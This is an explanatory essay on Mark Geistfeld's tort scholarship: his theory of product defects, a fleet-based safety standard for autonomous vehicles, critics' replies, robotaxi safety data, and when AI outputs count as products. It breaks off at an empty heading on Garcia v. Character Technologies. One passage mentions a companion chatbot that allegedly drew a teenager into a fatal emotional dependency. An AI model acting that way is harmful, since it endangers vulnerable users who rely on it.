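# Mark Geistfeld on tort liability for autonomous vehicles and AI

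## What makes a product defective: Geistfeld's theory of products liability

Mark Geistfeld is a professor at New York University School of Law who writes about tort liability, the legal duty to pay for wrongfully injuring someone, even without a contract. He is both a lawyer and an economist, with a doctorate from Columbia, and according to NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI’s new Principles of the Law*, he still works as an expert witness and consultant in tort and insurance cases. His five books and more than 50 articles and chapters deal mostly with how the law should prevent physical injury, who should pay for it, and how insurance affects the answers. His work on AI began with self-driving cars, for which he published a plan of liability, insurance and regulation in 2017.

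Geistfeld's views matter more than a professor's usually do because he leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, launched the project in October 2024 and made him its Reporter. It cannot make law, but it writes statements of the law that judges are free to follow and often do. The *ALI Reporter* (2026), the Institute's summer newsletter, mentions that the Hawaii Supreme Court has already adopted its new approach to punitive damages, from a volume still awaiting publication.

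That volume is a Restatement, the kind of work for which the Institute is best known. Restatements are mainly for courts and set down the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". Principles are mainly for legislatures, agencies and private bodies, though the Institute also addresses them to courts when a field, such as AI, is too new to have much established law. In the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld said that the first suits over chatbots and similar models largely concerned copyright and privacy, and that the case law was not yet worth restating. The project instead covers bodily injury and property damage.

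He gave a fuller account in a May 2026 interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. The idea grew out of a conference in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT. The hosts, the Carnegie Foundation and the RAND Corporation, worried that AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough and assumed that no rules would bind them until the federal government passed some. Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars were there to tell them that tort liability already applied. He describes the drafting as what lawyers do with any new machine. They take the existing rules and the reasons for them, think through the likely accidents, and work out what the rules require. He sees no point in inventing the best rules from scratch. The Institute's members would probably not approve them, and a court would have no reason to defer to them, since the Institute's expertise is in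 reading legal materials.

Little of this drafting is public as of December 2026, because the drafts are behind a sign-in on the project page, the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The page does name the participants. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School drafts alongside Geistfeld, and the many others include judges, law professors and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A draft goes to the advisers, then to the Institute's Council, then to a vote of the membership at an annual meeting, and it becomes the Institute's position only if approved. Members did not vote on the AI project in May 2026. The American Law Institute's meeting notice for the project (2026) set 30 October for a discussion of a new preliminary draft, and the next annual meeting is in May 2027. Geistfeld expects the whole work to take "easily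 a decade", but he expects courts to cite drafts long before it is finished. For now, outsiders who want to know his thinking have to read his own scholarship, which the Institute has not adopted.

### Carelessness, defect and a saw without a guard

Most injury suits rest on negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what the defendant did or failed to do, and that a reasonable person would have acted differently. Under strict products liability, a commercial seller must pay for an injury caused by a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. Geistfeld summarized the difference in the Consumer Finance Monitor interview by saying that courts look at how the product performed in a products case and at how its provider behaved in a negligence case.

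This is still far from liability for every injury a product causes. Kitchen knives cut people every day, but the sellers owe nothing because the knives aren't defective. Liability therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a defect.

Lawyers recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one saw blade out of thousands. A design defect is present in every unit because the design itself is too dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk or how to avoid it. Manufacturing cases can be straightforward because the product can be compared with its intended design, as H2O's open casebook *Products Liability* explains. That comparison doesn't help when the design itself is challenged, and courts have developed two other tests for those cases. Under the consumer expectations test, which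 comes from warranty law, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which comes from negligence, a design is defective if a safer alternative would have reduced risk by more than it cost.

A hobbyist who cuts off a finger on a table saw sold without a blade guard would probably lose a lawsuit under the consumer expectations test. The blade is in plain view, everyone who buys a saw knows it can badly injure a hand, and this saw was exactly as dangerous as it looked. If the blade had shattered on its first cut, the hobbyist would probably win without much testimony from engineers, because nobody expects a new saw to do that.

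The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safety feature with the cost of the injuries it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that one unguarded saw in 5,000 causes a $200,000 injury during its working life, for an expected injury cost of $40 per saw. A guard would prevent three quarters of that cost, or $30, while adding $15 to the price and $5 of inconvenience for the user. Because the guard's $30 benefit exceeds its $20 total cost, the saw is defective without it, even if the blade is plainly visible. If the inconvenience were $20 instead of $5, the guard would cost $35 in total and the unguarded saw would pass the test.

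### Section 402A and the Third Restatement

American courts inherited both tests, and the Institute helped shape each. In 1965 it published section 402A, the rule of strict products liability in its Second Restatement of Torts. The text, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints, makes a business seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" if the product reaches that person without substantial change. Under an official comment, the product must be more dangerous than an ordinary consumer who buys it with the common knowledge of the community would expect. Almost every state adopted the rule. By Geistfeld's estimate, section 402A took up about 14 pages, and the volume in which the Institute restated the same subject three decades later has more than 300.

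The Third Restatement of 1998 kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and judged designs and warnings by standards close to negligence. A plaintiff who challenges a design must propose a feasible alternative and show that it would have prevented the injury and that it strikes a better balance between risks and benefits, judged by what the maker could have foreseen. Consumer expectations became one factor among many and, in the Restatement's words, "do not play a determinative role in determining defectiveness". Geistfeld (2009) quotes this sentence with some puzzlement in *The Value of Consumer Choice in Products Liability*, because elsewhere in the Restatement expectations can sometimes decide a case.

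Gregory Keating of the University of Southern California explains the drafters' reasons for the demotion in a 2022 review of Geistfeld's work for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. A study commissioned by the Institute in 1991 had called it arbitrary to measure defects by "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers". Few car buyers, for example, have any view on how a fuel tank should behave in a rear collision at 40 miles an hour. Critics also objected that the test fails even when buyers understand the danger. Buyers expect an obvious danger, like that of the saw, so the maker can go on leaving off a cheap guard.

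The consumer expectations test is still in use, although Aaron Twerski, one of the two Reporters for the 1998 volume, described a consensus among scholars that it would "fade into oblivion". Almost 25 years later, Keating observes, most states had declined to rely on the risk-utility test alone. In 1978, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* allowed plaintiffs in California to prove a design defect under either test, but the state's supreme court later required the risk-utility test when the jury needs expert testimony, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) note. Clune (2024) surveyed the states for the *Fordham Law Review* and found that some build elements of risk-utility into the consumer expectations test.

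Defenders of the Third Restatement reply that judges have kept the old wording but decide cases by cost-benefit analysis. Counting cases probably cannot settle this, because both camps agree that courts weigh risk against utility in many design cases and disagree about why.

### Putting one test inside the other

Geistfeld argues that courts mean what they say when they call products liability strict. In his view, they upgraded strict liability by placing the risk-utility test inside a framework of consumer expectations, and never replaced it with negligence. He develops this argument in the third edition of his treatise, *Principles of Products Liability* (2020), and in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, "Strict Products Liability 2.0".

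Buyers hurt by bad goods had long been able to sue on the implied warranty, a promise that courts read into a sale. A seller who offers a saw implicitly represents that it will do what saws ordinarily do. If it doesn't, the seller has broken the promise, and care in manufacturing is no defence, much as a debtor who tried hard to pay still owes the money. Wolters Kluwer's *Strict Products Liability 2.0* (2021), a summary of a talk by Geistfeld, describes this warranty as the doctrinal basis of section 402A, the 1965 rule. Geistfeld thinks scholars have never properly worked out what the warranty does as a rule of tort because they know it mainly as a rule of contract.

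Geistfeld's theory first addresses malfunctions, meaning failures of a product to perform as it should. Consumers have actual, firm expectations here, such as that brakes will stop the car and saw blades will stay in one piece, but they have no way to enforce them. A buyer cannot tell which car on the lot is defective or inspect the factory's quality control, and can hardly write a contract that would make the maker do it properly. Strict liability addresses this problem by making the maker pay for every injury from a malfunction, which gives it a reason to run the checks that buyers cannot see. No one has to prove carelessness, and the expectations test gives a clear answer about whether the product was defective.

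Courts then began to apply the same rule to products that worked exactly as designed. The buyer's ignorance is different in these cases, because someone who buys an ordinary saw may have no idea how much safer it could have been, or at what price. If asked what they expected, these buyers will either have no answer or say they expected what they got. This weakness led the Institute's drafters to set the test aside.

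Geistfeld argues that if buyers do not know enough to form a sound expectation, the court should use the expectation they would have if they were well informed. His book calls the two kinds actual and reasonable consumer expectations, and presents the second as the rationale for the risk-utility test. A saw buyer pays for the guard through the price, puts up with its nuisance, and benefits from the injuries it prevents. A well-informed buyer would want the guard whenever the saving from fewer injuries exceeded the cost and nuisance together, as it does in the example ($30 against $20). A well-informed consumer's expectation therefore matches the result of a risk-utility comparison.

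Critics can reply that, as they always said, the result depends entirely on the comparison of costs and benefits, and "expectations" is only a label for it. Geistfeld's response, which Keating calls the original part of the theory, is that the comparison is made only from the point of view of a knowledgeable person who buys and uses the product. The court considers which bundle of features best serves that person, whereas a court that balances everything can count any cost or benefit, whoever bears it. Ordinary negligence cases usually set one person's freedom to act against another person's safety, and somebody has to decide how much the first should give up for the second. In a products case, the buyer both bears the burden of added safety and benefits from it. Geistfeld therefore thinks the warranty frames the safety problem correctly and negligence obscures it.

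The same reasoning applies to obvious dangers, where it separates a patent danger from a patent defect. Motorcycles are a patent danger. Everyone can see that they are riskier than cars, and some well-informed people want one anyway. Geistfeld's example of a patent defect is a car without airbags, because a well-informed buyer would refuse the risk and people accepted it only when no safer car was for sale. On the invented figures, the unguarded saw also has a patent defect. The hobbyist who lost under the simple consumer expectations test therefore has a claim under a consumer expectations test that assumes a well-informed consumer.

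This changes the results less than it might seem. In 2009 Geistfeld argued that consumer choice, properly understood, *justifies* the Third Restatement's design and warning rules, and that the drafters had obscured the best reason for those rules by playing down consumer expectations. Much of his later work takes the same approach. A plaintiff with a good alternative design should usually win under either his account or the Restatement's. The disagreement matters more for malfunctions, where consumers' actual expectations determine whether the product is defective and the plaintiff doesn't need to show an alternative design. Geistfeld has since developed that point in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), which reinterprets section 402A.

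### Keating's agreement and his doubts

Keating, a friendly critic who is also listed as a participant in the Institute's AI project, accepts Geistfeld's history. He agrees that when the 1998 drafters rejected the consumer expectations test, they were following academics' dislike of it more than the cases they were supposed to restate, and that warranty ideas are too deeply rooted in products liability law for a Restatement to remove. He also thinks Geistfeld's treatment of obvious dangers succeeds.

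His first doubt concerns guidance. Well-informed consumers may want different amounts of safety, and then the test reproduces the disagreement it was supposed to settle. In the saw example, the guard costs the hobbyist $20 all told and is worth having. A professional carpenter who makes awkward cuts all day might put the inconvenience alone at $20, which brings the total to $35, and would sensibly refuse the guard. Both are fully informed, so it is unclear which of them counts as "the consumer."

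Geistfeld comes closest to a reply in the Wolters Kluwer summary, where he argues that the vague rules on duty, breach and causation are often the negligence-based ones of the Third Restatement. He may well be right, since a court told to weigh a broad range of factors has at least as much trouble with the carpenter, but this shows only that the rival approach has the same problem. The motorcycle example seems to offer a better reply. If guarded and unguarded saws are both on sale and the difference is easy to see, buyers can pick the saw that suits them, and the court need not choose between buyers. The difficulty remains where a maker sells one model to everybody, or where buyers cannot see the difference.

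Keating's second doubt comes from a case, *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* Ford built a sport utility vehicle on a high, narrow wheelbase, which made it good off the road but surprisingly unstable on slick pavement. The design passed the risk-utility test because some buyers reasonably want a vehicle that can leave the road, but it failed the consumer expectations test because people driving on pavement legitimately expected it to be steadier. If the risk-utility test is simply a way to determine what a well-informed consumer expects, a split verdict like this should be impossible, yet courts in several states treat the two tests as separate grounds that can conflict.

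The layout of his book suggests that Geistfeld might respond by treating the rollover as a malfunction. The book covers malfunctions in a separate chapter from design defects and makes the consumer expectations test one of the ways to identify them. A vehicle that tips over in ordinary driving could count as a malfunction, in which case consumers' actual expectations would decide the case and the value of off-road driving would be irrelevant. That would justify the verdict but make the theory less tidy. The outcome would depend on whether a court sees a rollover as a failure to perform or as a known drawback of a useful design, and both descriptions of the Ford seem fair.

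The largest doubt about the theory concerns what it leaves out. Keating thinks Geistfeld may have corrected an account based entirely on negligence by offering one based entirely on warranty, when the law mixes contract with tort and bases some of its strict rules on enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the cost of the injuries its activity causes. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, recounts a rival history that supports Keating. In the 1980s, George Priest argued that states adopted strict liability so quickly because leading legal thinkers already accepted enterprise liability.

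Geistfeld addresses enterprise liability in a chapter on what he calls the problem with absolute liability. Liability works partly as insurance, which buyers pay for in the price of the product. He considers this insurance expensive, and treats the expense as a reason to require a defect before anyone has to pay. He calls the case for strict liability as a way of insuring the injured a "makeweight". His argument answers enterprise liability as a guide to what the rule should be, but it does less to show that the judges who adopted the rule in the 1960s and 1970s had warranty in mind.

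Geistfeld also acknowledges that a test based on what the buyer would want does not easily cover people who bought nothing. If the saw throws a piece of wood at a neighbour, the neighbour had no say in whether to pay for a guard, and what is best for the buyer may not be best for the neighbour. In a chapter on such bystanders, he describes strict products liability as inherently limited and turns to negligence to protect them. This is a side issue for table saws, but many of the people at risk from cars are pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles.

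## Autonomous vehicles: judging the fleet by its crash record

Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2017, sets out a plan for vehicles that need no human driver. He thinks ordinary negligence law works well enough when a person still has to watch the road. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of Geistfeld's approach, gives the example of Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip, despite seven warnings from the car, and a court can treat that as a driver's failure to take care.

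When a vehicle has no driver, the manufacturer becomes responsible for the driving. Scholars mostly agree, and Volvo and Mercedes have publicly accepted this. But the manufacturer still owes nothing for a crash unless the vehicle or its warnings were defective, and Geistfeld worried that companies could not predict how courts in different states would judge defects. He thought this uncertainty was slowing a technology that could prevent thousands of deaths.

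### One driver for the whole fleet

After an ordinary crash, a court looks at what one driver did in the seconds before it. Other people's driving records are irrelevant. In an autonomous fleet, the same operating system controls how every vehicle steers, brakes and gives way. Geistfeld calls this systemized driving, and he treats the operating system as a single driver of thousands of cars.

Geistfeld therefore argues that when a fully functioning vehicle crashes, the court should judge its design by the performance of the whole fleet, whatever the details of that crash. One crash is weak evidence about a system that drives millions of miles, much as one bad reaction is weak evidence about a drug. Under this approach, the court also doesn't have to search the code for a better way to program the car.

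The remaining question is mostly about testing. Driving software improves with experience, so the realistic alternative to selling a car now is to test it longer and sell it later. Geistfeld argues that the manufacturer has done enough if premarket data show the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. A fleet that meets this standard has a reasonably safe design under either of the two defect tests that courts use.

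### Why twice as safe?

Geistfeld bases the factor of two on a comparison of the harms and benefits of delay. At that point, he argues, the "minimum expected cost of more extensive testing" equals "the maximum expected safety benefit" (quoted in Casey 2019, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, a critique of this and other proposals).

The arithmetic behind this is probably as follows, using invented rates. Suppose conventional vehicles have 4 injury crashes per million miles. While an autonomous fleet stays in testing, people keep driving themselves, so each million miles of delay adds injury crashes equal to 4 minus the fleet's own rate. Further testing could at most reduce the fleet's rate to zero.

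| Fleet | Injury crashes per million miles | Cost of waiting | Most that waiting could gain | Twice as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| At the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |

Fleet A's design passes because the burden of more testing would exceed any possible benefit. Fleet B is a quarter safer than human drivers but fails, because more testing might still be worth the wait. Failing doesn't prove that B is defective, but its manufacturer loses the automatic defense to a design claim and would have to show that further testing would have achieved too little to justify the wait.

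Some would call even this threshold too demanding, since Fleet B would prevent injuries from its first day on the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that waiting for nearly flawless vehicles could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. Geistfeld's threshold is far below flawless, but it still delays some vehicles that are already safer than human drivers.

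Casey thinks the threshold is too low. He objects that Geistfeld does not define how to measure safety, and that nothing in tort law makes two a better number than three or three hundred. The law also does not usually compare a new product with the one it replaces. In Chicago in 1916, horse-drawn vehicles had nearly seven times the fatality rate per vehicle that cars had in 1997, so a similar rule for early carmakers would long ago have excused them from making cars safer. Casey also thinks the argument for two rests on a false choice, because a company can keep testing and improving vehicles after putting them on the road.

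That last objection partly supports Geistfeld, because if fleets keep improving after release, there is less reason to hold them back. But it also means that a test passed before the first sale is a poor guide to whether the design is still good enough five years later. The objection to using human drivers as the baseline seems harder to answer. If a competitor sold a system with 0.4 injury crashes per million miles at the same price as Fleet A's, an injured passenger could point to it as the safer alternative under an ordinary risk-utility test. Geistfeld's own well-informed consumer would also want the competitor's system, yet Fleet A passes because his test compares it with human drivers.

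### An insurance premium as a warning

A manufacturer whose fleet passes the design test must still warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash. Few people could interpret a crash rate per million miles, so Geistfeld proposes expressing the risk in dollars. Insurers would use the fleet's data to calculate a risk-adjusted annual premium for the vehicle, and the manufacturer would disclose it before the sale. If, hypothetically, one car cost $600 a year to insure and another $1,100, a buyer could compare their risks without knowing anything about software.

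This works because the operating system does the driving, so the owner's age and record matter much less than they do now. Pankey adds that, in Geistfeld's view, a proper warning also helps the manufacturer defeat a malfunction claim. A buyer who has learned that a fully functioning car will occasionally crash has little reason to expect that it never will. The manufacturer must separately explain where the car can safely operate, for example by warning against gravel roads or heavy snow.

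### A passing fleet hits a pedestrian

Suppose one of Fleet A's cars hits a pedestrian at dusk, with all its equipment working. Her lawyer can show that an attentive human would have stopped in time. Under Geistfeld's plan this doesn't prove a design defect, because the crash is one of the 1.6 per million miles that the fleet's record already includes. The premium disclosure deals with the duty to warn buyers, although the pedestrian never saw it. She would have to fall back on her health insurance or another form of first-party insurance, which pays the policyholder's own losses, unless one of the remaining liabilities applied:

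- Strict products liability would cover a crash caused by malfunctioning hardware, such as a failed brake or sensor.
- It would also cover malfunctions of the operating system caused by a programming error.
- Hacking by a third party would lead to strict liability too, though Geistfeld attaches a caveat.
- An ordinary products claim would be available if the manufacturer had not adopted a reasonably safe design, or given adequate warnings, for deploying the vehicle safely.
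- She could sue in negligence if the manufacturer had failed to treat bystanders and consumers equally when designing the car.
- Breaking the federal safety rules that Geistfeld proposes would itself count as negligence, which lawyers call negligence per se.

Casey's description of the plan as blanket immunity is therefore too strong. But liability depends largely on how a court distinguishes a programming error from a limit of a system that works as intended. Pankey imagines a car that has never encountered a black cat on black pavement, runs one over, and sends the data back to its manufacturer, which updates the whole fleet. The manufacturer is strictly liable if the failure to detect the cat was a programming error, but owes nothing if the failure was part of the inherent risk and the fleet's crash record is good enough. The same question would arise if the car hit a pedestrian in dark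 clothes.

The bystander problem is that the pedestrian, like the table-saw owner's neighbour, bought nothing, and the equal-treatment claim is Geistfeld's answer to it. A fleet average can hide harm to people like her. Suppose that 0.5 of the 4 injury crashes per million miles in conventional vehicles injure pedestrians, and that Fleet A's total of 1.6 includes 0.6 of this kind. Fleet A easily passes, even though its rate of pedestrian injury crashes is a fifth higher than that of conventional vehicles. That might be because the designers put passengers first, which would support a negligence claim, or because pedestrians are harder for the software to detect, which might not. In the second part of a podcast interview, Tucker Ellis' *How Novel is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* (August 2019), Geistfeld suggested that the bystander problem runs through all of tort law. He is right,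 but a court would still have to decide how to treat a fleet that makes everyone safer except pedestrians.

### The federal half of the plan

State courts could apply this approach on their own, but they would not do so uniformly, and no court is well placed to decide how many test miles are enough. Geistfeld therefore wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, to adopt two rules. One would specify the premarket testing, including road conditions, the split between freeway and city driving, and total mileage. The other would require manufacturers to disclose the inherent crash risk, as measured by the insurance premium.

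Pankey counts three rules because she lists mandatory post-sale software updates as a separate rule. She also describes the updates as a supplement to the testing rule, so the difference is mostly in how the rules are counted.

Complying with a federal standard does not usually end a tort suit, since a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. But Geistfeld derives these federal standards from the tort duties themselves, so a manufacturer that met them would also have met its tort duty in most states. In the remaining states, the rules would preempt, or displace, the state-law claims. Manufacturers would then have the same obligations nationwide to test vehicles and disclose the crash risk, while the liabilities listed above would remain under state law.

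He returned to the subject in a 2018 *Wake Forest Law Review* article, *The Regulatory Sweet Spot for Autonomous Vehicles*. In the first part of the Tucker Ellis podcast interview, *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argued that performance-based regulation would give companies certainty without holding back improvements.

Pankey broadly supports the plan but doubts that NHTSA will act on it soon. She also doubts that liability has slowed the industry as much as Geistfeld supposes, given the cost of the technology and the public's distrust of it.

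### Paying every victim from a fund

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford would take these crashes out of the tort system. They summarize their proposal in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. A federal fund, financed by assessments on manufacturers, would compensate people for bodily injury, including the pedestrian hit by Fleet A, whether or not the car was defective. Their main reason is that disputes over the design of complex software would be slow and expensive. Geistfeld shares this worry and tries to solve the problem with fleet data.

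Casey doubts that the disputes will be so hard. Of 120 accidents reported in California between January 2014 and September 2018, 86 happened while the vehicle was driving itself. Investigators could usually settle fault from the car's recorded data without examining the code. They blamed the automated system in only two of the 86, and Casey found no report that any of the cases had gone to trial. Juries can also infer fault from the way a machine behaved. In a case over a Toyota that accelerated suddenly, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million although the plaintiffs could not isolate the cause. The California crashes were early and mostly minor, so they are weak evidence about contested fatal crashes, but they do weaken the claim that software makes ordinary fault rules unworkable.

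*Commuting to Mars*, a published response to Abraham and Rabin, calls their system sensible for the way people use cars today but warns that it could stop working if that changes. Geistfeld's plan has a similar weakness. It assumes that buyers compare premiums before choosing a car, but someone who takes a ten-minute robotaxi ride never sees a premium.

Geistfeld has supported something close to a fund for the testing period. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Congress was then considering a bill that, by his account, would have removed all tort claims for injuries from such testing until federal standards were in place. Writing in Time, he objected that Brown had chosen to use an experimental technology and Herzberg had not. If Congress had to limit liability, he argued, it should copy the 1986 scheme for childhood vaccines, in which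 a tax on vaccines funds scheduled compensation and the injured give up their right to sue. This fits his roadmap, since a company can show that its fleet is twice as safe only by first driving among people who never agreed to take part. It is less clear why their claim to compensation should weaken once the fleet has passed the test, since pedestrians have no more choice about meeting the cars than before.

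Wansley (2021), in *The End of Accidents*, goes further than the fund and would make companies responsible for every crash in which their vehicle touches anything, even if the other driver was careless. Wansley argues that the best autonomous vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid ones that other people cause, and that a company has little reason to prevent those crashes if it doesn't pay for them. Geistfeld's threshold gives companies some incentive to prevent them if the data include every crash, whoever was at fault, but much of that incentive disappears once the fleet comfortably meets the threshold.

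### Negligent driving by a computer

Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about autonomous vehicle safety, objects to relying on the average. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add that an acceptably safe vehicle must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent in a human. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, its company should answer for that crash, however good its record is otherwise.

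Geistfeld considers this use of the reasonable-driver standard a mistake, according to Tucker Ellis's notes on the interview. The strongest argument for his position is that computers and people make different errors. A fleet might prevent a hundred crashes that drunk or tired drivers would have caused, but cause five that no sober person would have. Judging each crash by human standards holds the company liable for those five without counting the hundred it prevented.

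Human drivers get no such credit, though. Someone with thirty years of perfect driving still has to pay after running a red light. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a related objection that a drug company cannot excuse a death in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Koopman's standard would also be fairly easy to apply, since the car's recordings show what it did.

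Geistfeld's argument seems strongest as an account of how to judge a design, where the fleet's record is much better evidence than one crash. Judging designs this way does not require denying compensation to a person hurt by plainly bad driving. A legal system could use fleet data to decide which cars may be sold and still apply negligence to individual crashes. Companies would lose some of the certainty Geistfeld wants for them, but those whose fleets rarely crash would have few such claims to pay.

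### Robotaxis since the roadmap

Driverless cars are now an ordinary business in several American cities. Waymo, the market leader, provides more than 400,000 trips a week, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company and runs its cars only as fleets.

Waymo's published injury record is well past Geistfeld's threshold of twice as safe as human drivers, or 50 percent less harm. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, found 88 percent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers in the same areas. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that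 injured pedestrians, so this fleet's safety gains do not seem to come from putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Waymo was involved in both studies, and liability claims provide little evidence about the avoidable crashes that worry Wansley. Deaths are also too rare for firm conclusions. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 500 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was half that. A more awkward problem for Geistfeld's roadmap is that he wanted the proof before the cars went on the market, and Waymo produced much of it afterwards, in commercial service. Waymo's record also doesn't show that another company's operating system is safe, because under Geistfeld's theory that system is a different driver.

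Regulators have not adopted his plan. American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and no federal standard sets a crash rate that an automated driving system must achieve before release. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its occupant protection rules to vehicles without steering wheels, but those rules have little to do with how well the software drives. Federal and state authorities require companies to report more about crashes than ordinary drivers must, so some of the data Geistfeld's approach needs now exist. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, though, NHTSA finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to write new rules. In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) proposes that the agency use crash data to adjust its rules step by step, which might suit software that changes every few months better than a single test before sale.

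Calls for national rules continue, including Owens's (2025) case for a federal framework in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposal most like Geistfeld's came in June 2026 from Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes. According to *Ten Times Safer*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, the group wants fleets to be ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial deployment, and never worse than humans in any one operating environment. The newsletter's author, who contributed to the group's framework, thinks Waymo already meets the tenfold standard if its reported figures are true.

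The group would set a much higher bar than Geistfeld and would still compensate people injured by a fleet that meets it. Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) describes the group's plan for an industry fund, to which companies would contribute according to market share. The fund would compensate victims up to a set amount without proof of fault, and companies could dispute claims above that amount. The pedestrian hit by Fleet A would not have to show that anything was wrong with the car.

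## When AI counts as a product, and when it has malfunctioned

A car is still a product when software drives it, so a court can apply the law of defects directly to a robotaxi. With a chatbot, the court must first decide whether it is a product or a service, because strict products liability covers products, negligence governs services, and a chatbot supplies only words. The third edition of Geistfeld's casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025), has a chapter on this question for software and more than 50 review problems on injuries involving AI. Geistfeld recalls in it that his work on car crashes felt like a final examination on the whole subject of product liability.

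Geistfeld proposed an answer in his October 2026 paper "When Information Functions as a Product". Legal Theory Blog highly recommended the paper (*Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product*, 2026).

### Why tangibility matters

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. Judges therefore ask whether an AI output works like a tangible product. Geistfeld accepts this method but thinks it lacks a foundation, because neither courts nor scholars have explained why tangibility should matter. His example is a companion chatbot that allegedly drew a teenager into a fatal emotional dependency. The chatbot and an AI system that writes short stories both produce only words, so without a better theory the law has to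 treat them alike.

Geistfeld treats tangibility as a proxy for two criteria: whether a court can judge an item's safety without examining the provider's conduct, and whether the item can pass from hand to hand through a chain of distribution. He draws these from the clearest cases, physical tools and human labour. If the head flies off a new hammer, a court can judge the hammer without knowing anything about the factory. But a patient may die even after faultless surgery, so the court has to examine what the surgeon did. A hammer can also pass from factory to wholesaler to shop to buyer, which an operation cannot.

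AI systems sold commercially will usually meet the second criterion. The first is harder to apply because every AI output is information, so Geistfeld divides information into two kinds. Representational content describes an existing fact and is either true or false. Judgment-based content depends on how the provider used its discretion, and its quality can't be assessed separately from that use of discretion.

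Geistfeld connects this to liability through implied representation, a claim that a seller makes by putting something on the market. Someone who sells representational content implicitly claims that it is true, just as someone who sells a hammer implicitly claims that it will perform reasonably safely. A court can check either claim without asking how careful the seller was. An AI output therefore functions as a product if its safety rests on such a claim, and as a service if it doesn't.

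A company that markets a companion chatbot to adolescents implicitly represents that its conversations with them will be reasonably safe. A court can read the conversations as a whole and decide whether they were reasonably safe, so they function as a product. Sellers of AI-written fiction don't represent that the story is true, so its content functions as a service. A reader hurt while copying a stunt from an AI-written thriller would have to prove negligence.

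The two examples are more alike than they look. Much of what a companion chatbot writes is fiction, especially when it plays a character. It counts as a product because the way the company sells it implies that it is safe, and marketing a story generator to twelve-year-olds might imply the same. Geistfeld's distinction therefore depends heavily on marketing, which courts can at least look up.

### Medical advice from a general-purpose model

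Cases are harder when different liability rules apply to parts of the same conversation. For example, a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and then whether her stomach pain can wait until Monday. The chatbot gives twice the dose on the label and tells her to wait. The dose is representational and false, so strict liability should apply if she takes it. The advice to wait looks like a judgment made on incomplete information. A good doctor might have given the same advice and been wrong, so the user would need to prove negligence.

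A doctor who misstated the dose would face only a negligence claim, because personal advice does not pass through a chain of distribution. That difference is defensible, but many medical statements fall between fact and judgment. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" sounds factual but may summarize conflicting studies. Patients will call such statements factual, while companies will call them judgments. A company that sells a dedicated health assistant may also represent that the assistant's advice as a whole is reasonably safe, but it is less clear what the seller of a general-purpose model represents about medicine.

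Geistfeld argues that some consequences of the classification should apply to every output of a general-purpose model, even outputs that function as services, which would make the classification matter less. The law would hold the distributor to an expert's knowledge, and liability would extend through the chain of distribution. In his view, the line between products and services determines only how tort law enforces a single duty to put reasonably safe items on the market. His approach would help the woman with stomach pain, but she would still have to show what the company did wrong, which would probably require documents and expert witnesses.

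### Garcia v. Character Technologies

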